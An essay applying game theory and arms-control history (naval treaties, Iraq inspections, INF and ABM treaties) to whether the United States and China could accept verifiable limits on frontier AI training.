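# Zero-sum rivalry, shared interests and great-power limits on frontier AI

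## Zero-sum and shared interests: the terms and the prediction

Arms control is cooperation between rival states to limit their weapons or military activities. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 such agreements since 1713, making them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. Governments and researchers now ask whether a similar agreement could cover advanced artificial intelligence. A common answer is that states accept limits on a technology when their interests coincide and refuse them when one side's gain is the other's loss. The question here is whether that distinction predicts when great powers, above all the United States and China, will accept limits on AI development that each can verify.

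According to the US Treasury secretary, the American and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But neither government has accepted a ceiling on the training of its most capable models. A state may give up little that it wants by promising human control, and the promise reveals nothing to its rival. Accepting a ceiling slows work on which the state may think its future wealth and power depend, and requires it to trust, or find out, that its rival has slowed down too.

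Such a ceiling would apply to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. States could set it by compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Frontier AI is dual-use, with both civilian and military applications, so the terms of a deal may depend on how easily an observer can tell the two apart and how widely each country uses the technology. A verifiable limit is a restriction on a state's activity that other parties can check well enough to detect a serious breach in time to respond. They can check through inspections, which need the other side's consent, or through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools for monitoring a rival without its consent or help.

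### Zero-sum, shared and mixed interests

In a zero-sum contest, whatever one side gains the other loses, so no agreement can leave both better off. Two states dividing a fixed stretch of territory are in this position. A shared interest is the opposite extreme, where both sides prefer the same outcome and neither gains by departing from it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this harmony and gives the example of pure economic liberals, who think open trade is best for their own country whatever other countries do. Countries governed by such liberals need no treaty to keep their markets open.

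Arms control mostly involves mixed-motive situations, in which both sides gain from mutual restraint but each may also gain by cheating. The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin based their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control* on this idea. They defined arms control as military cooperation between "potential enemies in the interest of reducing the likelihood of war", its violence if it comes, and the costs of preparing for it. The military relationship with an enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", they wrote in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 journal article, extended the point to war itself, which it called a nonzero-sum activity.

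This was a bold claim at the time. Jervis recalls in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that in the late 1950s anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked looking "soft on Communism". Even hardened cold warriors accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about some things. But Schelling and Halperin placed the common interest in military policy, where most people expected the sharpest conflict, because both sides could lose a nuclear war. If that is right, a state can improve its own security by making its enemy less afraid of attack, which makes no sense in a zero-sum contest.

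Game theorists describe these situations by ranking four outcomes: both sides hold back, both race, only A races, or only B races. The tables below use the same four numbers in different orders. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and higher numbers are better.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race.

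| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and end with 1 each. If the game is played only once, neither side has a reason to keep a promise of restraint. Outside checks, or the prospect of retaliation in later rounds, can provide one.

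The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can trap a stag together but may leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Neither side wants to cheat a partner it trusts, but either may cheat if it doubts that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, holding back is at least as good for A only if A thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the fear of exploitation matters most here, and the example supports this. If the state left behind gets −6 instead of 0, A needs to be at least 87.5% sure of B. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does. Jervis illustrated this with the American debate over the hydrogen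 bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to let the Soviet Union get ahead for a while, whereas advocates expected catastrophe if Moscow got the weapon first.

Deadlock is a different matter, because both sides prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint.

| Deadlock | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

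In a deadlock, no inspection system can secure a deal, because neither side wants one. Both sides gain by moving from mutual restraint to mutual racing, so deadlock is not zero-sum. Oye points out that one side having these preferences is enough for deadlock. A state that expects to win a race comfortably can block an agreement that its rival would welcome.

Which table fits AI depends a good deal on what governments believe about the technology. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, as a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. If building such a system carries a real risk of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home, both states should prefer that neither build it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes a related argument, that AI itself could win the race and all of humanity lose. *A Costly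 Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay critical of the zero-sum view, says many American policymakers and think tanks hold that view because they expect the first country with AI of roughly human generality to turn it into a strategic advantage. A government could change its view by revising its estimate of the danger, even if the technology stayed the same.

### Relative gains and the price of distrust

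Even when both sides would gain from a deal, a rival may care about who gains more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco based a 1988 critique of theories of cooperation on this point. He argued that states have no world government to protect them, so they fear any partner whose power grows faster than their own and will give up large absolute gains to prevent this. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, sets out the formula Grieco used, in which a state's utility is its own payoff minus *k* times the rival's lead, and *k* measures how sensitive the state is to that lead.

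Lieshout found that Grieco's formula allows more cooperation than his verbal rule does. Suppose a deal gives one state 25 and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the state should refuse because its partner gains more. With *k* at 0.7, however, the state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, which is still above zero. Lieshout also objected that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally who gains far more from the alliance than it does. For governments that take the risk seriously, losing control of AI could be a similar common threat.

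Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, modelled the concern for relative gains and found that it impedes cooperation between two states but has less effect as more states compete. It also matters much less if the underlying game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of meeting it, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result on numbers did not depend on them. Robert Powell shifted attention from what states want to the constraints they face, arguing that a gap in gains becomes frightening when the state that gets ahead can use its lead against the other. If the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI, the two-state case applies, and there even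 Snidal's model shows relative gains impeding cooperation.

In a prisoner's dilemma, two sides might each get a material payoff of 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose each side judges an outcome by its own payoff minus *w* times its rival's. At *w* = 0, it cares only about its own payoff. At *w* = 1, it cares only about the difference between the payoffs, so the two sides' values add up to zero in every outcome and the contest is strictly zero-sum. Grieco's formula puts the same idea on a different scale, with *w* = *k*/(1 + *k*), so *k* = 1 corresponds to *w* = 0.5 and no finite *k* gives *w* = 1.

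Mutual restraint is now worth 3 − 3*w* to each side and a mutual race 1 − *w*, so the gain from restraint is 2(1 − *w*). This gain shrinks as rivalry grows but reaches zero only at *w* = 1. The temptation to cheat does not shrink, because a state that races alone leaves its rival with nothing and so still gets 4.

Now add inspection. Suppose the rival keeps to the deal and detects cheating with probability *p*. If it detects a cheat, both sides race and the cheat gets 1 − *w*; if it misses, the cheat gets 4. Compliance pays when

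3(1 − *w*) ≥ *p*(1 − *w*) + 4(1 − *p*), which gives *p* ≥ (1 + 3*w*)/(3 + *w*).

| Weight on the rival's payoff (*w*) | Gain from mutual restraint | Chance of detection the deal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 71% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 87% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

Rivalry short of pure zero-sum therefore means a deal needs more checking, but it doesn't rule the deal out. Two states that weigh each other's losses half as heavily as their own gains can still sign if each has about a 70% chance of catching the other cheating. At the same weight, the stag hunt above requires only a 40% chance of detection. That fits Snidal's finding, but once the weight *w* passes 0.25, a state that used to prefer mutual restraint begins to prefer racing alone, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

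The numbers are illustrative, and they overstate the prospects of a deal in two ways. First, they give both sides the same benefit from restraint. If restraint instead brings 2 to the leading state and 4 to the state behind, perhaps because the pause lets it catch up, the total is unchanged, but the leader now prefers a mutual race once *w* exceeds one third. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains block a deal only if states cannot divide the benefits in a way that preserves the existing balance between them. The benefits of a cap on AI training might be hard to divide this way, since a uniform ceiling would bind the leader first.

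The example also assumes that the victim of cheating can get back to an even race, which might not be possible in an AI race. A breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back, and the response window is the time the other side has to respond before that advance becomes decisive. If detection comes late and the cheat keeps a lead worth 2 instead of 1, the chance of detection needed at *w* = 0 rises from 33% to 50%. If the lead is worth more than 3, cheating is better than complying even when detection is certain. Fearon describes the general problem that retaliation stops working when cheating leaves the victim less able to retaliate later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies this idea to AI agreements and examines which kind of deal would least increase the first defector's chance of winning the race.

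Checking compliance can itself harm a state, because information that proves compliance may also expose weaknesses a rival can exploit. How much harm a state will accept depends on whether its rival is harmed too. If inspections harm both states equally, each will accept a loss of up to 2 rather than race, whatever the value of *w*. If they harm only one state, it will accept a loss of up to only 2(1 − *w*), which is 1 at *w* = 0.5. A rivalrous state needs more checking than a relaxed one, but will accept less of it when it alone bears the loss.

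### The prediction and three possible outcomes

The simple prediction is that great powers accept verifiable limits on a technology when they have shared interests in it, and refuse them when the contest is zero-sum. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) comes close to applying this to AI. It argues that viewing AI as a zero-sum race has turned ambitious proposals into "minimalist pledges", and cites the voluntary reports of the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, which leave every country free to protect its own competitiveness.

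Testing the prediction requires defining what counts as accepting a limit, since governments can agree on AI in different ways. A declaration states a principle or an intention but doesn't bind anyone to stop a particular activity. A limit without checks forbids or caps some activity, but each side must rely on the other's word or, at most, on the other's own reports. A verifiable limit adds the means to catch a serious breach in time. Proposals for an AI treaty often treat these as successive stages. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, begins with channels of communication and declarations on safe development, then adds commitments and the foundations of verification, and ends with a formal agreement in force. States may also stop at the first stage. A cap on the size of new training runs, an example in *Mechanisms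 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), gives both sides time to work on safety, but each needs some way to know that the other is complying.

Distinguishing these outcomes changes what the prediction implies. Vaynman notes that states whose interests truly coincide can often coordinate informally, without monitoring, while states convinced that the other side will cheat sign nothing. On her account, agreements with heavy monitoring appear when a state that had expected cheating becomes unsure and decides that cooperation is worth the risk. Verifiable limits are therefore more likely among rivals with mixed motives. A declaration is weak evidence of the signatories' motives, since governments may sign one either because they agree or because it requires nothing of them.

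States may also share an interest and fail to reach a deal. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), by the American defence research organisation CNA, observed that the United States, Russia and China all had an interest in avoiding nuclear use and proliferation, but judged the near-term prospects for cooperation "dim". Bargaining is one reason deals fail. Fearon points out that there are nearly always many ways to write a treaty, and that states which all prefer some treaty to none may hold out for the version that suits them best. The longer they expect the treaty to last, the more its terms matter and the harder they bargain.

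Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, adds that before inspection becomes a question, leaders have to want a deal enough to risk looking eager for one. He saw little sign that leaders in Washington, Beijing or Moscow thought the harm from having no deal was great enough to justify that risk. Fear of a disaster can change their minds. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that rivals can act fairly quickly once a threat looks large enough.

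The simple prediction would be weakened if states that saw a contest as close to zero-sum nevertheless accepted intrusive checks, or if agreement tracked the ease of inspection while interests stayed much the same. The worked example suggests why the second might happen. Interests set the chance of detection that a deal needs, but the technology determines whether inspectors can reach it and what else they would have to see. Moderate rivals might agree to limit objects that satellites can count, yet fail to limit an activity that looks like ordinary business from outside. The question for AI is how much agreement depends on interests, which set the amount of checking a deal needs, and how much on technology, which determines how burdensome that checking is.

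### Judging interests before the outcome

This theory can't be tested if the only evidence of a shared interest is the agreement itself, because it would then fit any outcome. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a training cap in 2028, an analyst could say that their interests had converged. If the talks collapsed, the same analyst could say that the contest was zero-sum.

Wagner warned in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually poor models of international conflict. Oye turned this warning into advice for researchers: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". The advice is a sensible reminder that states often fail to agree because they do not want to, but using it to classify cases would be circular, because it infers states' interests from the outcome those interests are supposed to explain. Fearon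 complained that theorists had no good way to assign preferences to real cases, so they spent most of their effort arguing about which preferences were right.

Fearon's own example is the nuclear arms race of the 1950s. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestrained race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow, which is deadlock. Fearon read the evidence differently. In June 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy "cannot indefinitely sustain the effort to match our military output", so he may well have wanted the race to end, but later and on better terms. The absence of a treaty is consistent with both readings, so only evidence from before the outcome can help to choose between them. Public statements from that period may mislead, however. On Fearon's account,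 Dulles supported the "Open Skies" plan for mutual aerial inspection because it would deflect pressure for arms control while the United States pursued a race in which it was doing well.

Analysts should therefore judge interests by what leaders said and what was at stake before the outcome was known. Private records deserve more weight than speeches, and actions that required a sacrifice deserve more weight than either. Analysts should judge each limit separately, since two states may share an interest in one and compete fiercely over another. They should also judge each state's interests separately, because one unwilling state is enough to cause deadlock. If the evidence points both ways, they should leave the case unclassified.

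Jervis quotes an unusually explicit document, a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would follow if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it recommends building. It leaves out the case in which neither builds, so it doesn't show whether Britain would have preferred mutual restraint to a mutual race, which is the preference that separates a prisoner's dilemma from deadlock.

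Much of the talk about AI has the same gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* quotes an American legislator's fear that with overly strict rules "we'll wind up ceding ground to China", and cites a Chinese discussion in which failure to develop appears as the greatest threat to security. Both statements were made before any deal, so they can be used as evidence. But they express a fear of holding back alone, which a state would have in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and deadlock. Finding out which game the two governments think they are in would require knowing what they say, and what they spend or give up, when offered a deal in which both stop.

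## What the history of arms agreements between rivals shows

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states do not save more of this money. If two rivals can foresee roughly where an arms race will leave them, they could agree to that outcome now and both be better off. Political scientists have long asked why states go to war when they could settle in the same way. Arming is harder to explain, because wars are rare and nearly every state arms nearly all the time.

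Coe and Vaynman think the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains only half of the problem. A state can let its rival inspect it to prove that it is not building missiles, though it cannot easily prove that it would fight hard in a war. With enough access, the rival would discover any cheating at once, and neither side would need to trust the other or share its aims. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because inspections can harm the inspected state militarily, a problem they call the transparency-security trade-off.

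### Secret arming and the price of inspection

In their model, state A tries to watch state B, which may arm in secret. In each period they divide a set of disputed issues worth 1. A can make B an offer or take a costly action against it, such as an attack, sanctions or a military build-up of its own. B chooses whether to admit inspectors, accepts or rejects the offer, and then chooses whether to invest in arms. An investment costs *c* and succeeds within the period with probability λ. A always notices a success, because B wants to use its new strength as leverage, and notices an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ. A never raises a false alarm.

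Without a deal, B arms if the expected gain exceeds the cost, and A either tolerates this or responds with conflict. B also keeps inspectors out. According to the online appendix to Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, B does so because A could use what inspectors learned to fight more effectively or bargain harder, not to hide its arming, which A already expects.

Now suppose B promises not to arm, and A relies on its own satellites and spies to check. B will keep the promise if

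δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *c*.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. *G* is what B gains by becoming newly armed, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it. B multiplies this gain by the chance of success, discounts it slightly by δ because it comes a period later, and subtracts the cost of the attempt. On the left-hand side, *S* is what the two sides together save by not arming or fighting. A can offer B up to this amount for complying and withdraw it if it learns of the cheating, either because the attempt succeeds (λ) or because it fails and A detects it (τ(1 − λ)). The deal therefore needs some minimum value of τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

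If satellites and spies fall short of this minimum, B can admit inspectors and raise τ. Coe and Vaynman prove that if openness did B no military harm, some level of inspection short of perfect would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. This result assumes that each period is short, so that B can expect to add only a little to its strength before A can react. It would fail for a technology in which a single hidden step could be decisive, which is what some people fear from a breakout in AI.

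Openness usually does some harm, however. If inspections raise what A could get from a conflict to *I*, the deal must also satisfy a security requirement:

1 + δ*I* − *c* + δ[λ*N* + (1 − λ)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

Here *N* is what B could get from a conflict once armed, and *V* is what B gets without a deal if its attempt to arm fails. A is tempted to attack or build up its forces while it has the inspectors' findings, and B is tempted to expel the inspectors and start arming. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute over time. If the two temptations add up to more than that, no division of the issues can satisfy both states.

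To illustrate how the two requirements interact, suppose δ is 0.99, so that everything in dispute is worth 100. A conflict would leave A with 50 and an unarmed B with 40, so avoiding it saves 10. Each attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 1.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | B's gain from arming | Detection needed in each period | Most that inspections can add to A's 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 11% | 8 |
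| 10% | 50 | 33% | 6 |
| 20% | 30 | 37% | 5 |
| 20% | 50 | 87% | 1 |

A faster or more decisive weapon makes a deal harder because it requires more checking and reduces the exposure B can safely accept. The detection figures apply to a deal without inspections. They rise somewhat once inspections strengthen A, because A then has to keep more of the savings.

Inspectors need more access when a weapon is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to civilian goods. Checking a ban on producing the uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons would involve inspecting a few large plants, while checking a ban on assembling the weapons could require visits to many military bases. How much a state risks revealing to inspectors also depends on how open it is. Foreign inspectors will learn little that matters where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on public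 affairs, but the same visits could reveal a great deal where the army owns the sites and the government hides the condition of its forces and economy.

### Iraq after 1991

Coe and Vaynman test the argument in three settings, including the long dispute over Iraq's weapons. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors went to Iraq to verify that it had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States kept the sanctions in place, carried out air strikes and invaded in 2003. Both governments would have been better off exchanging verified disarmament for an end to the sanctions and attacks.

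American intelligence could not have verified this on its own. Iraq had concealed the extent of its nuclear programme before the war and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Inspectors had to see the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for concealing the programmes. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the same office protected him from assassination. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all of Iraq's obstruction was at such sites, and high-level American officials read it as evidence of hidden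 weapons.

These recordings are unusually good evidence, since Saddam's officials had no reason to perform for each other. Still, the case may not isolate the trade-off as well as Coe and Vaynman suggest. They treat the American campaign against Saddam as largely a means of ending his weapons programmes. But a 1998 American law made it official policy to support his removal, and a government that wanted him gone regardless of his weapons might never have accepted a clean inspection report as final. If so, the two sides were close to deadlock, and less threatening inspections would not have prevented the war.

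### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships but failed to limit armies and air forces. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of the signatories' battleships and aircraft carriers, as well as the size of individual ships and their guns. The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections.

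The naval treaties between the world wars did not need inspections, because a battleship took years to build and shipyards worked largely in the open. The British Admiralty wrote in 1932 that on numbers of ships and the size of guns "there can be no real doubt as to the facts". Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage, but not a large one. A state that discovered a breach would also have years to respond before the new ship was ready.

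Armies and air forces were much harder to count. A country with conscription could turn its civilians into soldiers quickly, and an aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers. American negotiators ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended and the military one began. Inspections could have helped. The Allies had supervised German disarmament closely after the Treaty of Versailles, and even the French admitted that this had worked.

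France would not sign an agreement without inspections, but Britain refused to be inspected. Its stocks of war material had fallen so low that the Admiralty thought them tolerable only while other countries did not know. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had also guaranteed France against German attack under the Locarno treaty of 1925, and inspectors would have shown the French how little the guarantee was worth. The United States feared that inspections would reveal too much to Japan about American defences in the Philippines.

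Coe and Vaynman also consider whether states limited battleships because they saw them as offensive weapons, but in the appendix they report little support for this in the British and American records. Delegates argued about which weapons were offensive, but each tended to describe the weapons their own country relied on as defensive.

The contrast between ships and aircraft is strong evidence that ease of checking matters, because the same governments were negotiating in the same years. But their interests differed between the two cases. At sea, Britain, the United States and Japan all faced a building race that would strain their budgets. On land, France wanted to keep Germany permanently weaker, which Germany had good reason to resent. The end of the naval treaties also suggests that interests mattered. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and competition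 in large ships resumed. Battleships were still as easy to count as in 1922, but Japanese politics had changed.

Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers could have made land forces easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, so that any vehicle would have revealed a breach. No government would have given up its lorries and tractors for this. A limit on a technology with large civilian benefits can be easy to verify and still do far more harm than the arms race it prevents.

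### Inspection and satellites in the Cold War

American and Soviet officials understood from the start that inspections could verify disarmament but also expose secrets. The CIA observed in a 1951 study that more thorough inspections would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but reveal more American secrets. It expected the Soviet Union to gain heavily from detailed inspection of atomic research, and the United States to gain more from general information about a closed society. In a 1959 proposal to the UN, the Soviet Union acknowledged that disarmament needed inspections, but warned that states could use the findings against each other until disarmament was complete.

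Washington usually asked for more inspections and Moscow for fewer. Moscow's position seems to have depended less on ideology than on what inspections would expose, since it accepted them in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, where they exposed nothing on Soviet soil. In the nuclear test negotiations, the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Their 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

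Coe and Vaynman also compare two attempts to limit long-range missiles. Negotiations over a freeze failed in 1964, while the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1972 had improved enough for each side to count the other's missile silos from space. But the United States had far more long-range missiles in 1964, so a freeze then would have locked in Soviet inferiority. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers and had more reason to accept a ceiling, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of better monitoring from that of a change in Soviet interests.

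Internal Soviet discussions are much less accessible than American ones, so for the early Cold War Coe and Vaynman rely on public Soviet statements and American assessments of Soviet motives. A government that does not want a deal can object to spying because that sounds better than admitting it prefers to arm, and historians cannot tell from the other side's files whether the objection was sincere. Archives also contain little about limits that officials never proposed because they expected a refusal.

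The Iraqi, interwar and Cold War arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off clearly arose in major rivalries, but it is unclear how much of the spending it caused, since some of these states may have preferred to arm even if checking compliance had no drawbacks.

### How uncertainty about a rival leads to agreements

In Coe and Vaynman's model, good monitoring can make a rival's intentions irrelevant. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman returns to intentions because monitoring rarely works well enough, with few enough drawbacks, to do that. She argues that whether a state thinks a treaty is worthwhile depends on how sure it is about its rival's intentions.

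A state that is no longer certain its rival will cheat may take a risk on a heavily monitored treaty. Vaynman also describes a second route, hedging, in which states that had relied on informal restraint become less confident of each other, so they write the arrangement down and exchange some information. She describes uncertainty as greatest when a state sees a 50% chance that its rival has strong incentives to cheat, because at 10% or 90% it has a firm expectation.

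A simple calculation shows why this produces different kinds of agreement. Suppose a state gains 2 if both sides hold back, loses 4 if its rival cheats, and gets 0 without a deal. Exchanging reports lowers its payoff by 0.2 but halves the loss from cheating. Inspections lower its payoff by 0.6 but prevent that loss completely, so the state loses only 0.6 if its rival cheats.

| Chance that the rival would cheat | Best choice for the state |
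|---|---|
| Below 10% | Informal restraint |
| 10% to 20% | Agreement with reports |
| 20% to 70% | Agreement with inspections |
| Above 70% | No agreement |

Converging interests can therefore make verifiable limits more or less likely. A state whose estimate of the chance of cheating by its rival falls from 90% to 60% still thinks cheating is probable, but it now prefers an agreement with inspections to none. If it became nearly certain of the rival's good faith, it would forgo inspections. If the burden of inspections were 1.2 instead of 0.6, they would never be the best choice. The state would accept a deal based on reports up to a 45% chance of cheating and refuse any deal beyond that.

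Vaynman traces the uncertainty to domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or mass protests may change a country's foreign policy, but foreign governments often cannot tell whether they will. She argues that the possibility of change is enough to make an agreement more likely, even if nobody knows whether the new leader is better or worse than the old one.

To test this, Vaynman built a dataset of agreements between adversaries, which covered 1816 to 2007 in her 2014 doctoral dissertation. After controlling for other influences on arms control, she found that leadership change and public unrest made an agreement more likely. Such volatility led pairs of states that had been relatively cooperative towards lightly monitored agreements, and pairs that had been highly competitive towards intrusive ones. The book relies on the same distinction. In it, Vaynman uses logistic regression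 to estimate whether a pair of states signs an agreement, and related models to estimate how much information the agreement requires them to share.

The book also examines the 1999 Lahore Declaration, in which India and Pakistan promised each other notice of missile tests after a modest improvement in relations and changes of government in both countries. Vaynman treats this agreement as a hedge. Egypt and Israel took a greater risk in their 1979 peace treaty, which followed food riots in Egypt and an election in Israel that brought a new party to power.

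These results are averages over many pairs of states, and they rest on a count of signed agreements that includes both the Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed on Germany, and treaties that equals negotiated freely. Two states may have no agreement because they are too friendly to need one or too hostile to imagine one, and Vaynman needs separate evidence about their relationship to tell which. Governments also change far more often than they sign arms treaties, so volatility may create an opportunity for a deal without making one likely.

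A signature also doesn't show that the parties complied or that the limit lasted. Any count of agreements reached would still include New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, though it expired in February 2026. NTI's *What Do Americans Love More than Apple Pie?* noted that the treaty's expiry left the two largest arsenals without limits for the first time in 50 years.

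### How the INF Treaty became possible

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is the main example in Vaynman's book and an important one for Coe and Vaynman. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it on 8 December 1987. It abolished their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and provided for inspections inside both countries.

Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the INF missiles were smaller and travelled on launchers that could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials then reconsidered the proposal because Soviet inspectors in the United States might learn about stealth technology, radar and industrial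 processes. The CIA even recommended doing without inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, American negotiators proposed permanent access to only one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the arrangement gave Washington enough assurance at much less risk to its secrets. Meanwhile, the Soviet leadership had changed its mind about inspections. According to Politburo records and memoirs, Soviet leaders had come to see the military's objections as a way to hide waste and incompetence, with little bearing on the balance of power.

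Vaynman explains that the two governments were willing to look for such a compromise because each, while still distrusting the other, had become less certain that cooperation was hopeless. On 10 September 1987, senior officials met President Reagan in a Miami hotel room to settle the treaty's remaining problems, chiefly verification. They disagreed about whether the new leaders in Moscow really intended to limit their arms. In memos from late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had discussed Reagan's falling popularity, his party's losses in the midterm elections and the Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran.

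The two explanations are compatible, and one treaty is not enough evidence to tell how much each contributed. The sensor was a technical improvement that made inspection less of a burden. The Soviet reassessment came from new leaders, who decided that the plants' secrets mattered less, although neither the plants nor the secrets had changed. The burden of inspection therefore depends partly on political judgement, and it can fall when a government changes its view of its own military.

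The treaty's later history suggests why continuing checks matter. Its inspections ended in 2001, as the parties had agreed. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

### Limits as a way to compete

All of this assumes that states seek limits to save money or reduce danger. The historian John Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that states have also used agreements to gain an advantage. A state may try to restrict the weapons in which its rival is stronger and leave itself free to develop those in which it leads.

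His main example is the Nixon administration's policy in SALT I. By the late 1960s the Soviet Union was building long-range missiles quickly, while the United States had stopped adding to its own. The Americans led in accuracy and in fitting several warheads to one missile. Their missile defence programme was unpopular in Congress, and in 1969 the Senate came within one vote of blocking it. Moscow worried that superior American technology might make such defences work. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not restrict multiple warheads. Washington gave up defences that Congress might have cancelled anyway, slowed the Soviet build-up and kept competing where it was ahead.

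Both governments could regard the ABM Treaty as a good bargain because they worried about different weapons. In a strictly zero-sum contest, two states could both sign only if at least one had misjudged the effect. The treaty shows that states can pursue relative gains within an agreement if it covers enough different things for them to trade. Coe and Vaynman argue that even leaders who believe in nuclear superiority should prefer to secure it as cheaply as possible, so the belief alone does not explain why they refuse limits.

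The treaty was also easy to check. Missile defences needed huge radars that took years to build and were visible to satellites. In 1983 the United States discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, long before it could have supported a national defence. In 1989 the Soviet government admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Satellites were better than ever by 2002, but the United States withdrew that year because it now wanted the defences that the treaty prohibited. As with the naval treaties, easy checking helped make the agreement possible but could not preserve it once a party's interests changed.

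### Two proclaimed common dangers

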